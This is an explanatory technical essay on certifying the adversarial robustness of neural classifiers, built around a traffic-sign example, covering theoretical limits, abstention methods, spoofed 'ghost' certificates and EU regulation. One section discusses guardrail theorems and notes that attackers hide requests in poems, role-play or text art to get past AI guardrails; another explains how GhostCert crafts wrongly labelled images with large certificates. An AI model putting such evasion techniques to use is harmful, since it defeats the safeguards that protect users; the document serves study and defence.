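A signature on an update proves who issued it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the new network is robust. A manufacturer could unknowingly sign a supplier's network that contains one of the backdoors described above. Old versions also keep their valid signatures, so the car has to refuse them to prevent an attacker from reinstalling one with a known weakness.

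Each certificate should identify the exact network and environment it covers by recording the hash of the weights, the numerical precision, the software library, the processor and the batch size. A graphics driver update can change the order of addition without changing the weights. If the proof depends on that order, the manufacturer has to repeat the proof or show that the new order gives the same results.

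The time needed for recertification depends on the method. For a test set of 10,000 photographs, a Lipschitz check that needs 5 milliseconds per image finishes in less than a minute, while randomized smoothing at 14 seconds per image takes about 39 hours on one graphics card. With branch-and-bound, if 5% of the images reach a limit of 1,000 seconds, those images alone take almost six days. A car maker that updates its classifier every week has a practical reason to choose a method that certifies quickly.

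If a proof covers a range of weights, an update that stays within that range needs no new proof. BFAVerifier's intervals cover changes to one parameter at a time, so they don't cover ordinary retraining, which changes many at once.

The manufacturer should also compare the old and new results image by image. If certified accuracy is 60% both before and after an update, 5% of the photographs may still have lost their certificates while another 5% gained them. The total would be the same even if every photograph that lost its certificate showed a stop sign.

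## Why unbounded perturbation spaces cannot be fully certified

Every certificate described so far covers a set of perturbations with a stated limit. A norm ball limits distance, a rotation certificate limits the angle, and a patch certificate limits the area, though it lets the attacker use any colours. A proof that the sign classifier resists every possible change would be more reassuring, but it faces four separate obstacles. People often confuse these obstacles, which differ in strength and in what would remove them.

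| Obstacle | How strong it is | What removes or reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| The set contains inputs with different true labels | Certain, for any classifier and any method of proof | A smaller or better-shaped set |
| No algorithm can answer every case | Proved for some networks whose inputs can have any size | A limit on input size or numerical precision |
| Certificates weaken, or costs multiply, as dimensions are added | Proved for randomized smoothing; a matter of cost for grids | Another method of proof, or fewer parameters |
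| The attacker makes a change outside the set | True of every certificate, though some robustness may carry over | A larger set, or a classifier that can abstain |

### Changes that alter the right answer

If an attacker may turn any image into any other, S(x) contains every image for every x. Robustness then requires F(x′) = F(x) for every pair of images, so the classifier must give all of them the same label. Better training or better proofs cannot make a useful classifier meet this requirement.

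Requiring robustness at every possible image forces a classifier to give all images the same label, even if the radius is tiny. The three-pixel stop sign (0.4, 0.5, 0.8) and the speed limit sign (0.4, 0.9, 0.5) are an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 apart. If a classifier were robust at every image for a radius of 0.1, the first sign could be changed into the second in five steps of 0.1 without the label ever changing. Any two images can be connected by such steps. A useful classifier must therefore lack robustness at some images, which is why certified accuracy counts certified test images and doesn't require a certificate at every possible image.

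A norm ball around a single test image can also contain images with different true labels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity-based adversarial examples, where the perturbation changes the classifier's label but not the true label, from invariance-based ones, where it changes the true label but not the classifier's.

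A large ball around an image x can include images with a different true label, while a small one leaves out harmless changes. A distance measure would avoid this trade-off only if every image with the same true label as x were closer to x than every image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because a program with such a measure could label any new image by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

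They tested the trade-off on handwritten digits, the only images for which researchers had achieved robustness at large radii. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

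| Alteration | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| Program, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 26% |
| Program, ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | 88% |
| Program, few changed pixels (about 26 on average when it succeeded) | 55% |

One of the tested networks had a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 digits the program altered within that radius, the network's output matched the original label 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels only 12% of the time. The proof behind the 87% correctly shows that the network's label stays the same throughout the ball, but certified accuracy also depends on the assumption that the original label stays correct there, which is often false at this radius.

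Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. On the digits that people relabelled at a radius of 0.4, an undefended network's labels matched theirs 51% of the time, while the labels from two networks designed to resist attacks matched 16% and 8% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against larger and larger perturbations, agreement with people's labels kept falling. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

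Certificates for colour photographs use much smaller radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people about CIFAR-10 images, and another in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain. The common radius of 8/255 is below both, although this doesn't prove it safe for every image.

A certified radius can be too large when the objects that determine the label are small or faint. Suppose that turning the 3 on a speed limit sign into an 8 requires changing ten pixels, and that fog has reduced the contrast between the digits and the background to 0.3. Thirty colour values then change by 0.3 each, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.6. A certificate with a radius of 2 would prove that the classifier labels both signs "speed limit 30", although the second sign now shows a limit of 80.

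### What no algorithm can decide

For a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs in a bounded range, branch-and-bound can always determine whether the robustness property holds, but it may take a very long time. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so there is no known method that solves every case quickly.

One can see the connection by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

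1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

is 1 if this clause is true and 0 if it is false. Inputs between 0 and 1 could cheat, so the network also subtracts a penalty of a − ReLU(2a − 1) for the variable a, and likewise for the others. The penalty is zero only if the variable is exactly 0 or 1. If the network adds up the values of all the clauses and subtracts the penalties, its output can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly find the highest output of any ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

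NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. It doesn't stop verifiers from solving many large ones, such as the VGG-16 instances in the 2026 contest.

Undecidability is a stronger obstacle, since it means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. It can arise when inputs have no maximum size, and graph neural networks accept graphs of any size. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, and each node carries a list of numbers. For every node, each layer adds up the neighbours' numbers and feeds the sum, together with the node's own numbers, into a small neural network. A node classifier labels one node, while a graph classifier adds up the results from all nodes and labels the whole graph.

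*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that no algorithm can verify robustness for all message-passing graph classifiers if the permitted graphs can be arbitrarily large. The theorem also requires that nodes can have enough neighbours and that their numerical labels can express enough information.

The proof builds on Post's correspondence problem. Given a set of tiles, each with one word on the top half and another on the bottom, the problem is to decide whether some row of them, with repeats allowed, spells the same text along the top and the bottom. For example, placing a tile with "a" above "ab" to the left of one with "ba" above "a" spells "aba" on both halves. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles, because the length of the shortest solution has no computable limit.

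Sälzer and Lange turn the puzzle into a graph classifier in three steps:

1. They represent a row of tiles as a graph, with numbers at the nodes that encode the letters and their order.
2. They write linear conditions on each node's numbers and the sum of its neighbours' numbers. Some graph meets all the conditions exactly when the puzzle has a solution.
3. They build a graph classifier that can output 0 exactly when such a graph exists.

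An algorithm that could always tell whether a graph classifier can output 0 would thus solve Post's problem, which no algorithm can do. A small change to the argument extends it to robustness, because a classifier fails a robustness property exactly when some permitted graph leads to a wrong output.

Node classifiers become verifiable if there is a limit on how many neighbours each node can have. A two-layer network can use information only from nodes at most two steps away from the node it is classifying. If no node has more than three neighbours, the network uses at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 nodes, however large the graph is. A verifier then has only finitely many arrangements of nodes to consider, each with a fixed number of inputs.

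Limited precision can also restore decidability. Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, study the problem of deciding whether some node in some graph can receive a given label. They obtain decision procedures for networks whose units level off at a maximum value, but some of these results fail for ordinary ReLU units, whose outputs can grow without limit. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, consider networks that store every value in a fixed number of bits. Some of these networks have a global readout, which gives every node a sum over the whole graph.

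| Networks and permitted graphs | Difficulty of finding a counterexample |
|---|---|
| Graph classifier with exact numbers, graphs of any size | Undecidable |
| Node classifier with exact numbers, limited number of neighbours | Decidable |
| Quantised network with global readout, graphs of any size | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Quantised network without global readout, graphs of any size | PSPACE-complete |
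| Quantised network with global readout, limited number of nodes | NP-complete |

NEXPTIME contains problems for which even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time, and it is provably harder than NP. Quantisation therefore makes an algorithm possible but not practical. Limiting the number of nodes, however, reduces the difficulty to that of ordinary ReLU networks.

These theorems rule out a method that works for every network, but they still allow sound but incomplete verifiers and methods that answer narrower questions. For example, *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding et al., 2026) verifies models of electric power grids by fixing the graph and letting only the measurements at its nodes and lines vary within bounds.

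Undecidability doesn't affect the sign classifier, which always receives 3,072 numbers. It also doesn't affect a text model that accepts texts only up to a fixed length, because the number of possible texts is finite.

### How certificates weaken in high dimensions

Randomized smoothing gives weaker ℓ∞ certificates for larger images, because an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d for an image with d pixel values.

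For the earlier example with R = 1.16, this gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.021 on a 32 by 32 colour image, or about five of the 255 brightness steps. For a common ImageNet input, which has 150,528 numbers, the radius falls to 0.003, less than one step. An ordinary digital image can change only in whole steps, so this ℓ∞ ball contains no image other than the original.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that independent noise of any common shape has the same problem. They consider a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and switches its label when the sum passes a threshold. Random noise largely cancels in this sum. If the noise on each of the d pixels has standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the same direction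 moves the sum by εd, so the attack outweighs the noise once ε is well above σ/√d. A smoothing certificate has to hold for every base classifier with the observed vote shares, including this one.

With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 99% and 1%, the bound limits the ℓ∞ radius on the larger image to 0.0091, or 2.3 brightness steps. The bound holds for any continuous, symmetric noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels.

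Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming independence. They show that certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier requires noise whose variance, in at least 99% of the pixels, grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The larger image has 49 times as many numbers as the smaller one, so its noise needs a standard deviation 7 times as large. With Gaussian noise and a 99% vote, certifying a radius of 8/255 on the larger image takes a σ of about 5.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would hide almost all of the picture. Blum and colleagues conclude that smoothing cannot certify an ℓ∞ radius much larger than the ℓ2 radius divided by √d.

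*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives upper limits for every ℓp norm, under a weak condition on accuracy. A condition of this kind is necessary because extremely wide noise makes any classifier robust by obscuring the image.

A better denoiser can raise the vote shares but cannot remove these limits. They apply to any proof that treats the base classifier as a black box, but not to verifiers that analyze the network's weights.

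Describing changes by a few parameters avoids the dependence on pixels, but each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations to check. If a manufacturer divides the possible changes to a sign into 2,000 angles, 100 scales and 100 brightness levels, the combinations form 20 million cells. At one millisecond per cell, checking one photograph takes about five and a half hours. Adding 100 levels of blur raises the total to 2 billion cells and about 23 days. Each cell also needs its own bound to cover the values between grid points.

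Smoothing over the parameters can reduce this computation, since changes such as brightness need no grid. The number of cells therefore limits particular methods and compute budgets, and a faster method or fewer parameters can ease this limit.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

A certificate for one set of inputs implies nothing about inputs outside it. A certified classifier could be changed to mislabel every input outside the certified sets, and each certified robustness property would still hold. Only further tests or proofs can establish whether a particular classifier is also robust to other perturbations.

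Tests show that such robustness can be very limited. Tramèr and colleagues note that a digit classifier trained against attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. They also cite several studies in which training against one kind of small perturbation made a network more vulnerable to another. The background changes that defeated Gilmer and colleagues' digit classifier are another example. But some robustness does carry over, as it did when researchers tested TSS models on corruptions outside their certificates.

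Real attackers often choose changes that researchers haven't listed. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of explicit images that spammers had altered to get past filters. The spammers used seven main types of conspicuous change, such as placing a large coloured rectangle over the picture. There is no reason to expect a defence designed for faint noise to work against these changes.

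The problem is harder for text because no formula generates every rephrasing of a sentence. The safeNLP benchmark, in Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 contest, replaces this open-ended set with boxes. An encoder turns a sentence and generated variants of it into lists of numbers. The benchmark draws a box around them, and the verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

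Suppose the encoder produces two numbers for each sentence and the classifier has to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine.

| Sentence | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Are you a robot? | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Are you a machine? | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| r u a robot | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Is there a person at the other end? | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the generator produced only the first three sentences, the box runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in one dimension and from 0.6 to 0.8 in the other. The fourth sentence has much the same meaning but lies outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it. The box could also contain a sentence with a different meaning, and a classifier that is robust across the box would answer that sentence wrongly. Many points in the box correspond to no sentence, so a failure at one of them may be a false alarm. The proof also starts from the encoder's output, so it doesn't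 establish where the encoder will place a new sentence.

A larger generator would cover more variants, but nobody can show that it produces every sentence an attacker might write. The box precisely defines which texts the proof covers.

### Theorems about guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the guardrails that AI companies use to block unacceptable requests to their models. NIST (2026) announced the result as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes it as a proof that any finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt, but Vassilev's theorem is narrower than that.

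Vassilev first considers an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy blocks some of these prompts. He argues that the set of blocked prompts is infinite because one can always lengthen an unacceptable prompt by adding harmless text. A checker accepts a true statement if it comes with a proof that the checker can verify. According to the theorem, for every checker there is a true statement about the blocked prompts that it never accepts, whatever proof it is given.

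The unprovable statement has the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so they can output only finitely many prompts, and the statement is true for infinitely many blocked ones. Suppose a program searches through all prompts and proofs until it finds a blocked prompt for which the checker accepts the statement, then outputs that prompt. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large n it is much shorter than n. If it found such a prompt, it would be a short program that outputs the prompt, which contradicts the statement. So for large n the checker can never accept the statement for any blocked prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many of them.

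This argument concerns the length of programs that output prompts the policy already blocks. Vassilev then concludes that any policy will miss some adversarial prompts, but the proof doesn't show how this follows. A policy that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because the theorem applies to it but no prompt gets past it. Such a policy would be useless, so a stronger theorem would have to account for the acceptable prompts that a policy must let through.

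Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept only prompts up to a maximum length. The number of prompts is then finite, so testing them all is possible in principle, though not in practice. One case in this proof also relies on a false statement, so the checker's failure to accept that statement does not show a limit on what the checker can prove.

The practical case for Vassilev's conclusion is stronger than his theorem. Language is ambiguous, and attackers can hide a request in a poem, a role-play or a picture made of text characters. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. He also points out that his proof doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack, and that adding rules against newly found attacks makes their task harder.

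*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a limit on guardrails that decide whether a computer may run a given program. In the paper, a guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. No algorithm can be both when the danger lies in what a program does, because it would have to decide an undecidable property of program behaviour. A finite blacklist cannot even be sound, since infinitely many programs have the dangerous behaviour.

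A guardrail can still be sound if it is allowed to block some harmless programs. For instance, it could allow only a short list of programs that people have verified. The limit also applies to general programs, whereas a classifier with a fixed input size and a fixed amount of arithmetic is far simpler.

### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

Allowing a classifier to abstain makes some guarantees possible for arbitrary inputs. In the model that Goldwasser and colleagues study, a classifier learns from labelled examples and then receives a batch of unlabelled test inputs. The attacker knows everything about the classifier and may replace any test inputs with anything. After seeing the batch, the system decides which inputs to label and which to reject.

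Suppose each input is a single number and the right answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. The training examples at 4, 5 and 6 are "yes", and those at 2 and 9 are "no". The interval must begin between 2 and 4 and end between 6 and 9. A system that declines to label inputs in these two gaps and labels the rest makes no errors, wherever the attacker places the test inputs.

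Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other kinds of classifier:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on a large share of the test inputs that remain.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat the search until no such classifier exists.

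The proof assumes that the true labelling is a classifier of this type. If h were wrong on too many of the remaining inputs, the search would continue, because the true labelling would agree with h on the training data and disagree on those inputs. Few errors can therefore remain once the search stops. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, and ordinary test inputs come from the same source, so it rejects few of them.

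For two classes, with n training examples and n test inputs, the theorem sets the limit

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share ε* of the test inputs receive a wrong label. The system also rejects at most a share ε* of the test inputs as they were before the attacker changed any.

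The theorem sets no fixed limit on the share of received inputs that the system rejects. This share can be as high as ε* plus the share the attacker altered. If ε* is 5% and the attacker replaces 30% of the batch, the system may reject up to 35% of it. If the attacker replaces the whole batch, the system may reject all of it. An attacker can therefore still stop the system from answering, but can rarely make it give a wrong answer.

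The method also needs a lot of data. A linear classifier for images with 3,072 numbers has a VC dimension of 3,073. By the formula, bringing ε* down to 5% requires about 66 million labelled photographs and equally many test photographs. Deep networks can have much larger VC dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, errors and rejections cannot shrink faster than √(d/n), up to constant factors, so a better algorithm would not greatly reduce these numbers for every problem.

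The guarantee also weakens if no classifier of the chosen type is perfect. If the best one has a 2% error rate on both training and test data, no method can guarantee that the rates of wrong labels and of rejected ordinary inputs both stay below 5%.

Access to the test batch is essential because an attacker who finds one error can submit it repeatedly. Each copy may look normal on its own, and only the cluster is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with a test set of handwritten letters, half of them ordinary and half thousands of nearly identical copies of a few misclassified ones. SelectiveNet, a method that chooses what to reject without seeing the test set, mislabelled 76.78% of the letters it accepted. When the second half was instead capital letters, which were absent from the training data, its error rate was only 0.81%. A simplified version of their method, which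 trains a model to tell training inputs from test inputs, had low error on both test sets and rejected few ordinary letters.

A follow-up, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), notes that its algorithms are not robust to small perturbations in the usual sense. They may reject a slightly altered image that a certified classifier would have to label correctly.

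A car must classify the sign ahead before it can collect a large batch of photographs. The manufacturer could still examine each day's photographs from all its cars and find a cluster of strange signs at one junction. That would help protect cars that arrive the next day, but not the first car to misread a sign.

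## Writing a robustness requirement that can be checked

A robustness requirement has to name a perturbation set, give evidence that attacks will stay within it, and state what the system does when they don't. A certificate cannot replace the last two parts, because it shows only that the classifier's prediction stays the same across the set around a given input, so a misclassified image can have a valid certificate too.

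### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certified radius limits how close the nearest image with a different predicted label can be, as *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out. Researchers usually present it as a limit on how close the nearest adversarial example can be, which is equivalent only if the classifier has correctly labelled the image at the centre of the ball. Researchers can check this in academic tests, where the true labels are known, but a car on the road has no true labels to check against.

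In the three-pixel classifier, the stop sign (0.4, 0.5, 0.8) has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.3. If an attacker changes it to (0, 0.9, 0.3), the score drops to −1.3 and the label becomes "speed limit". The altered image's certified radius is 1.3 / 3, or about 0.43, which is larger than the original's even though the label is now wrong.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input, and that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information. They also worry that users will interpret "guaranteed" too broadly and neglect other protections, in which case certificates may provide more "security theater" than security.

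The paper allows one exception, for attackers whose changes have a known limit, and this exception matters more than the paper's conclusion suggests. Suppose no attacker can move an image by more than ε, and the car certifies the photograph it receives at a radius larger than ε. The original photograph then lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier would have given it the same label. The label can still be wrong, but only if the classifier would also have misread the untouched sign. In the example, the attacker moved the image by about 0.75. An attacker limited to 0.4 could not have done this, and the certificate at 0.43 would have been trustworthy. The system's security therefore depends on the evidence that attackers are limited to ε.

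### Spoofed certificates

*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) introduces GhostCert, an attack designed to produce large certificates for wrong labels. An ordinary attack can stop as soon as the label changes, but GhostCert looks for an image that the network misclassifies even after random noise is added. It does this because randomized smoothing certifies a large radius when a large majority of noisy copies get the same label.

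The attacker knows the network and its noise level. GhostCert finds the regions of the image that most influence the prediction and matches them to the outlines of objects. It then adjusts the pixels in those regions to increase the network's error on noisy copies of the image, while keeping the ℓ2 norm of the change within a chosen limit.

In one ImageNet example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. A perturbation of length 4 gave it a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23. An earlier method, Shadow Attack, needed a perturbation of length 13.28 to reach a radius of 1.14 on the same photograph.

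For each setting, Vo and colleagues attacked 100 images that the classifier had labelled correctly and certified. Against a smoothed ensemble of three networks with σ = 0.25, GhostCert caused a certified wrong label in nearly 100% of cases, and in more than 80% when the attack had to produce one particular wrong label. Against DensePure, a classifier with a diffusion denoiser, its success rate at the same noise level ranged from 30% to 100% as the permitted length rose from 2 to 10.

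This is consistent with the smoothing theorem. The perturbation has length 4, ten times the original certified radius of 0.40, so the first certificate never covered it. The second certificate is also correct, since it only guarantees that images within 1.23 of the altered photograph receive the same wrong label. Two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, so the attacker had to move the image by at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63. Vo and colleagues stress that their attack doesn't invalidate the certificates.

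A change of length 4 can be faint on an ImageNet input because, spread evenly over the input's 150,528 numbers, it changes each by only about 2.6 of the 255 brightness steps. On a 32 by 32 photograph of a sign, a change of the same length would shift each number by about 18 steps. In a user study, people judged GhostCert's images more natural than Shadow Attack's in 58% to 74% of comparisons. A comparison with the original photographs would have been stronger evidence that the changes are faint.

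The attack can also force a classifier to abstain. In targeted attacks on a single smoothed network with σ = 0.5, the classifier abstained on 84% of images with perturbations of length 2 and on 45% with perturbations of length 10. If a car braked hard whenever its classifier abstained, an attacker could stop traffic by forcing abstentions.

### Three kinds of claim

A certificate for each input is the strongest claim, but it takes a lot of computation and is often unavailable. Two alternatives make a claim about averages instead.

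*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests a classifier against one named attack with a fixed norm and size. It defines risk as the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The attacker may choose the most harmful combination of the attack's other settings, such as the number of steps. The classifier passes if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that its risk under this combination exceeds α. A classifier whose risk exceeds α passes with probability at most ζ.

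Their experiments use α = 10%, ζ = 5% and 1,000 ImageNet images. Under their formula, the most harmful settings may succeed on no more than about 80 images. The limit is below 100 because a classifier with a true risk slightly above 10% could, by chance, show a lower risk on the sample. Testing every combination of settings would take too long, so the method searches for the worst one and uses a stricter threshold in case the search misses it.

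Feng and colleagues call this certification, but it only puts a confidence limit on empirical robustness. It doesn't prove robustness over a perturbation set, and a better attack could succeed more often. They also note that nobody can control the risk if the attacker can choose a perturbation of any size. Repeated testing weakens the result further. If a manufacturer tests ten independent versions of an unsafe classifier, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

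Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, start from real certificates and replace most of them with a cheap check, called a proxy. In its basic form, the method works as follows:

1. Compute smoothing certificates for a few hundred unlabelled photographs.
2. Add noise once to each photograph and record how confident the network is in its label.
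3. Choose a confidence threshold that few of the photographs without a certificate exceed.
4. On the road, add noise once to each new photograph and approve its label if the confidence exceeds the threshold.

The goal is a limit α, such as 5%, on the share of photographs that the proxy approves even though an attacker has changed their label. An attacker can also raise the network's confidence, so the limit in step 3 has to be stricter than α. By the smoothing theorem, it is

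Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where r is the attacker's ℓ2 radius. With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, the stricter limit is 2.7% for r = 0.14 and 0.4% for r = 0.5. For r = 0.75 it is only 0.08%. The method counts one extra failure as a precaution, so with 500 photographs it cannot establish a rate below 1/501, or 0.2%. This explains why Zargarbashi and colleagues report no results for the basic method at that radius. It would need at least 1,200 photographs.

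On ImageNet with r = 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of the images, using 2,000 runs of the network per image. The proxy approved 56.11% using 51 runs, 50 of them used only to choose the label. Certified accuracy fell from 56.08% to 48.53%. At r = 0.5 it fell more, from 47.62% to 28.04%.

The 5% limit applies to all photographs, not just the approved ones. At r = 0.5 the proxy approved 29% of the images, so the guarantee would allow about one in six approvals to be false. The measured rate of false approvals was far lower, at 0.26% of all images. The guarantee also averages over sign types, so if stop signs made up 4% of the photographs, the proxy could wrongly approve every attacked stop sign without exceeding the limit. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the clean photographs resemble those used to set the threshold, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who picks an unusual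 junction.

| Claim | What the operator can assert | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for each input | No change in the stated set alters the label of this photograph | Whether the label is right; changes outside the set |
| Bound on risk under a named attack | This attack, at this size, makes the classifier misread at most 10% of photographs, according to a test that wrongly passes a classifier at most 5% of the time | Other attacks; which photographs fail |
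| Marginal guarantee | On average, at most 5% of photographs are approved with a label that an attacker has changed | The risk for a particular photograph, sign type or place |

For the sign classifier, a marginal guarantee could help decide which photographs need a full certificate. In the fallback mode that Zargarbashi and colleagues tested, this reduced the average number of runs from 2,000 to 829. But a marginal guarantee would be a poor basis for trusting the label at a junction that an attacker has chosen.

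### What laws and standards require

In the European Union, the main text is Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. High-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through redundancy and fail-safe plans, and must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples, poisoned training data and other attacks specific to AI.

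Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers fog on a sign in its paragraph on errors and faults, and a sticker placed to fool the classifier in its paragraph on attacks. It sets no norm, radius or pass level for either, but it instructs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and offers its analysis as a guide for the standards and benchmarks meant to support them.

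Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so a delay in publishing the standards won't postpone them again.

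Some products in Annex I follow a different route. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that, for aircraft, the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and that the aviation authorities keep their own procedures. The Act treats type-approved cars similarly, so a car maker would meet the substance of Article 15 through vehicle rules rather than through the article itself.

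The technical standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The user has to state the range of inputs over which a property should hold and decide which result is good enough. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that the trained model is stable and robust under those conditions. The applicant chooses the ranges and has to justify them to EASA.

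All three texts thus let the developer choose the perturbation set. Safety engineers may also exclude attacks from that set. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by an industry group that included Airbus and Renault, lists robustness among the main challenges but excludes cybersecurity from its scope, so an analysis with the same scope would cover the fog but not the attacker's sticker.

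### The requirement for the traffic-sign classifier

The following table covers the three entry points from the threat model. Its numbers and findings are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to replace them with its own measurements.

| | Scene and sensor | Input data | Model and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | One sticker of any colours inside a 5 by 5 square of the 32 by 32 image | A change of at most 2/255 in each colour value | One flipped bit in one stored parameter, lasting at most one second |
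| Justification | Inspectors found that 90% of tampered signs had a single sticker no more than 10 cm wide | Noise and compression stayed within this range on 1,000 recorded drives; the camera signs its images, so an intruder cannot replace them | No outside software runs on the computer; measured error rates make two flips within a second negligible |
| Proof or test | Double masking, checked on 10,000 test photographs | Branch-and-bound on the same photographs; counterexamples replayed on the car's computer | Interval bounds for every parameter; a hash check every second, tested with deliberate faults |
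| Pass level | Certified accuracy of 80% overall and 70% for each type of sign | Certified accuracy of 90% overall and 80% for each type of sign | No single flip changes the label of any of 500 stored photographs; the hash check detects all 10,000 deliberate faults |
| Fallback outside the bound | If the label conflicts with the map, treat the sign as unread and follow the stricter rule | Discard images with an invalid signature or too much noise and use the map | Stop using the classifier, reload the weights and alert the driver; repeat the proofs after every update |

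The pass levels have to allow for sampling error. To show with 95% confidence that certified accuracy is at least 80%, the classifier must score about 80.7% on 10,000 independent photographs. With 43 types of sign, each type has only about 230 photographs, so a 70% minimum requires a measured value of about 75%. If the 1,000 drives are independent and none exceeded the noise limit, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all drives exceed it.

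Every proof must cover the classifier that the car runs. If the car uses double masking, a noise certificate for the network's ordinary prediction isn't enough, because the defence returns a label based on 36 masked copies. The verifier can instead prove that the network labels each of the 36 copies correctly for every permitted change. The defence then returns the correct label in its first step. The bit-flip proof must also cover the masked copies and, judging by BFAVerifier's results, probably limits the manufacturer to a small network.

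Each column is a separate claim. The test photographs already contain ordinary noise, so the sticker proof applies to realistic pictures, but it doesn't cover a sticker combined with the most harmful noise within 2/255. Tilt, blur and brightness need their own columns. The requirement should also list known changes that no proof covers, such as two stickers, projected light and heavy snow. Without this list, a reader could assume the pass levels cover all tampering.

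The car cannot use its certificates to recognise a change outside the bound, since spoofed images can have large certificates too. The fallbacks therefore rely on separate information, such as a map, an image signature or a hash. Maps can be wrong, and roadworks change speed limits, so conflicts will occur even without an attacker. The manufacturer needs to set a limit on these false alarms, for example one per 1,000 signs, and must show that the fallback is safe, which rules out braking hard at every unread sign.

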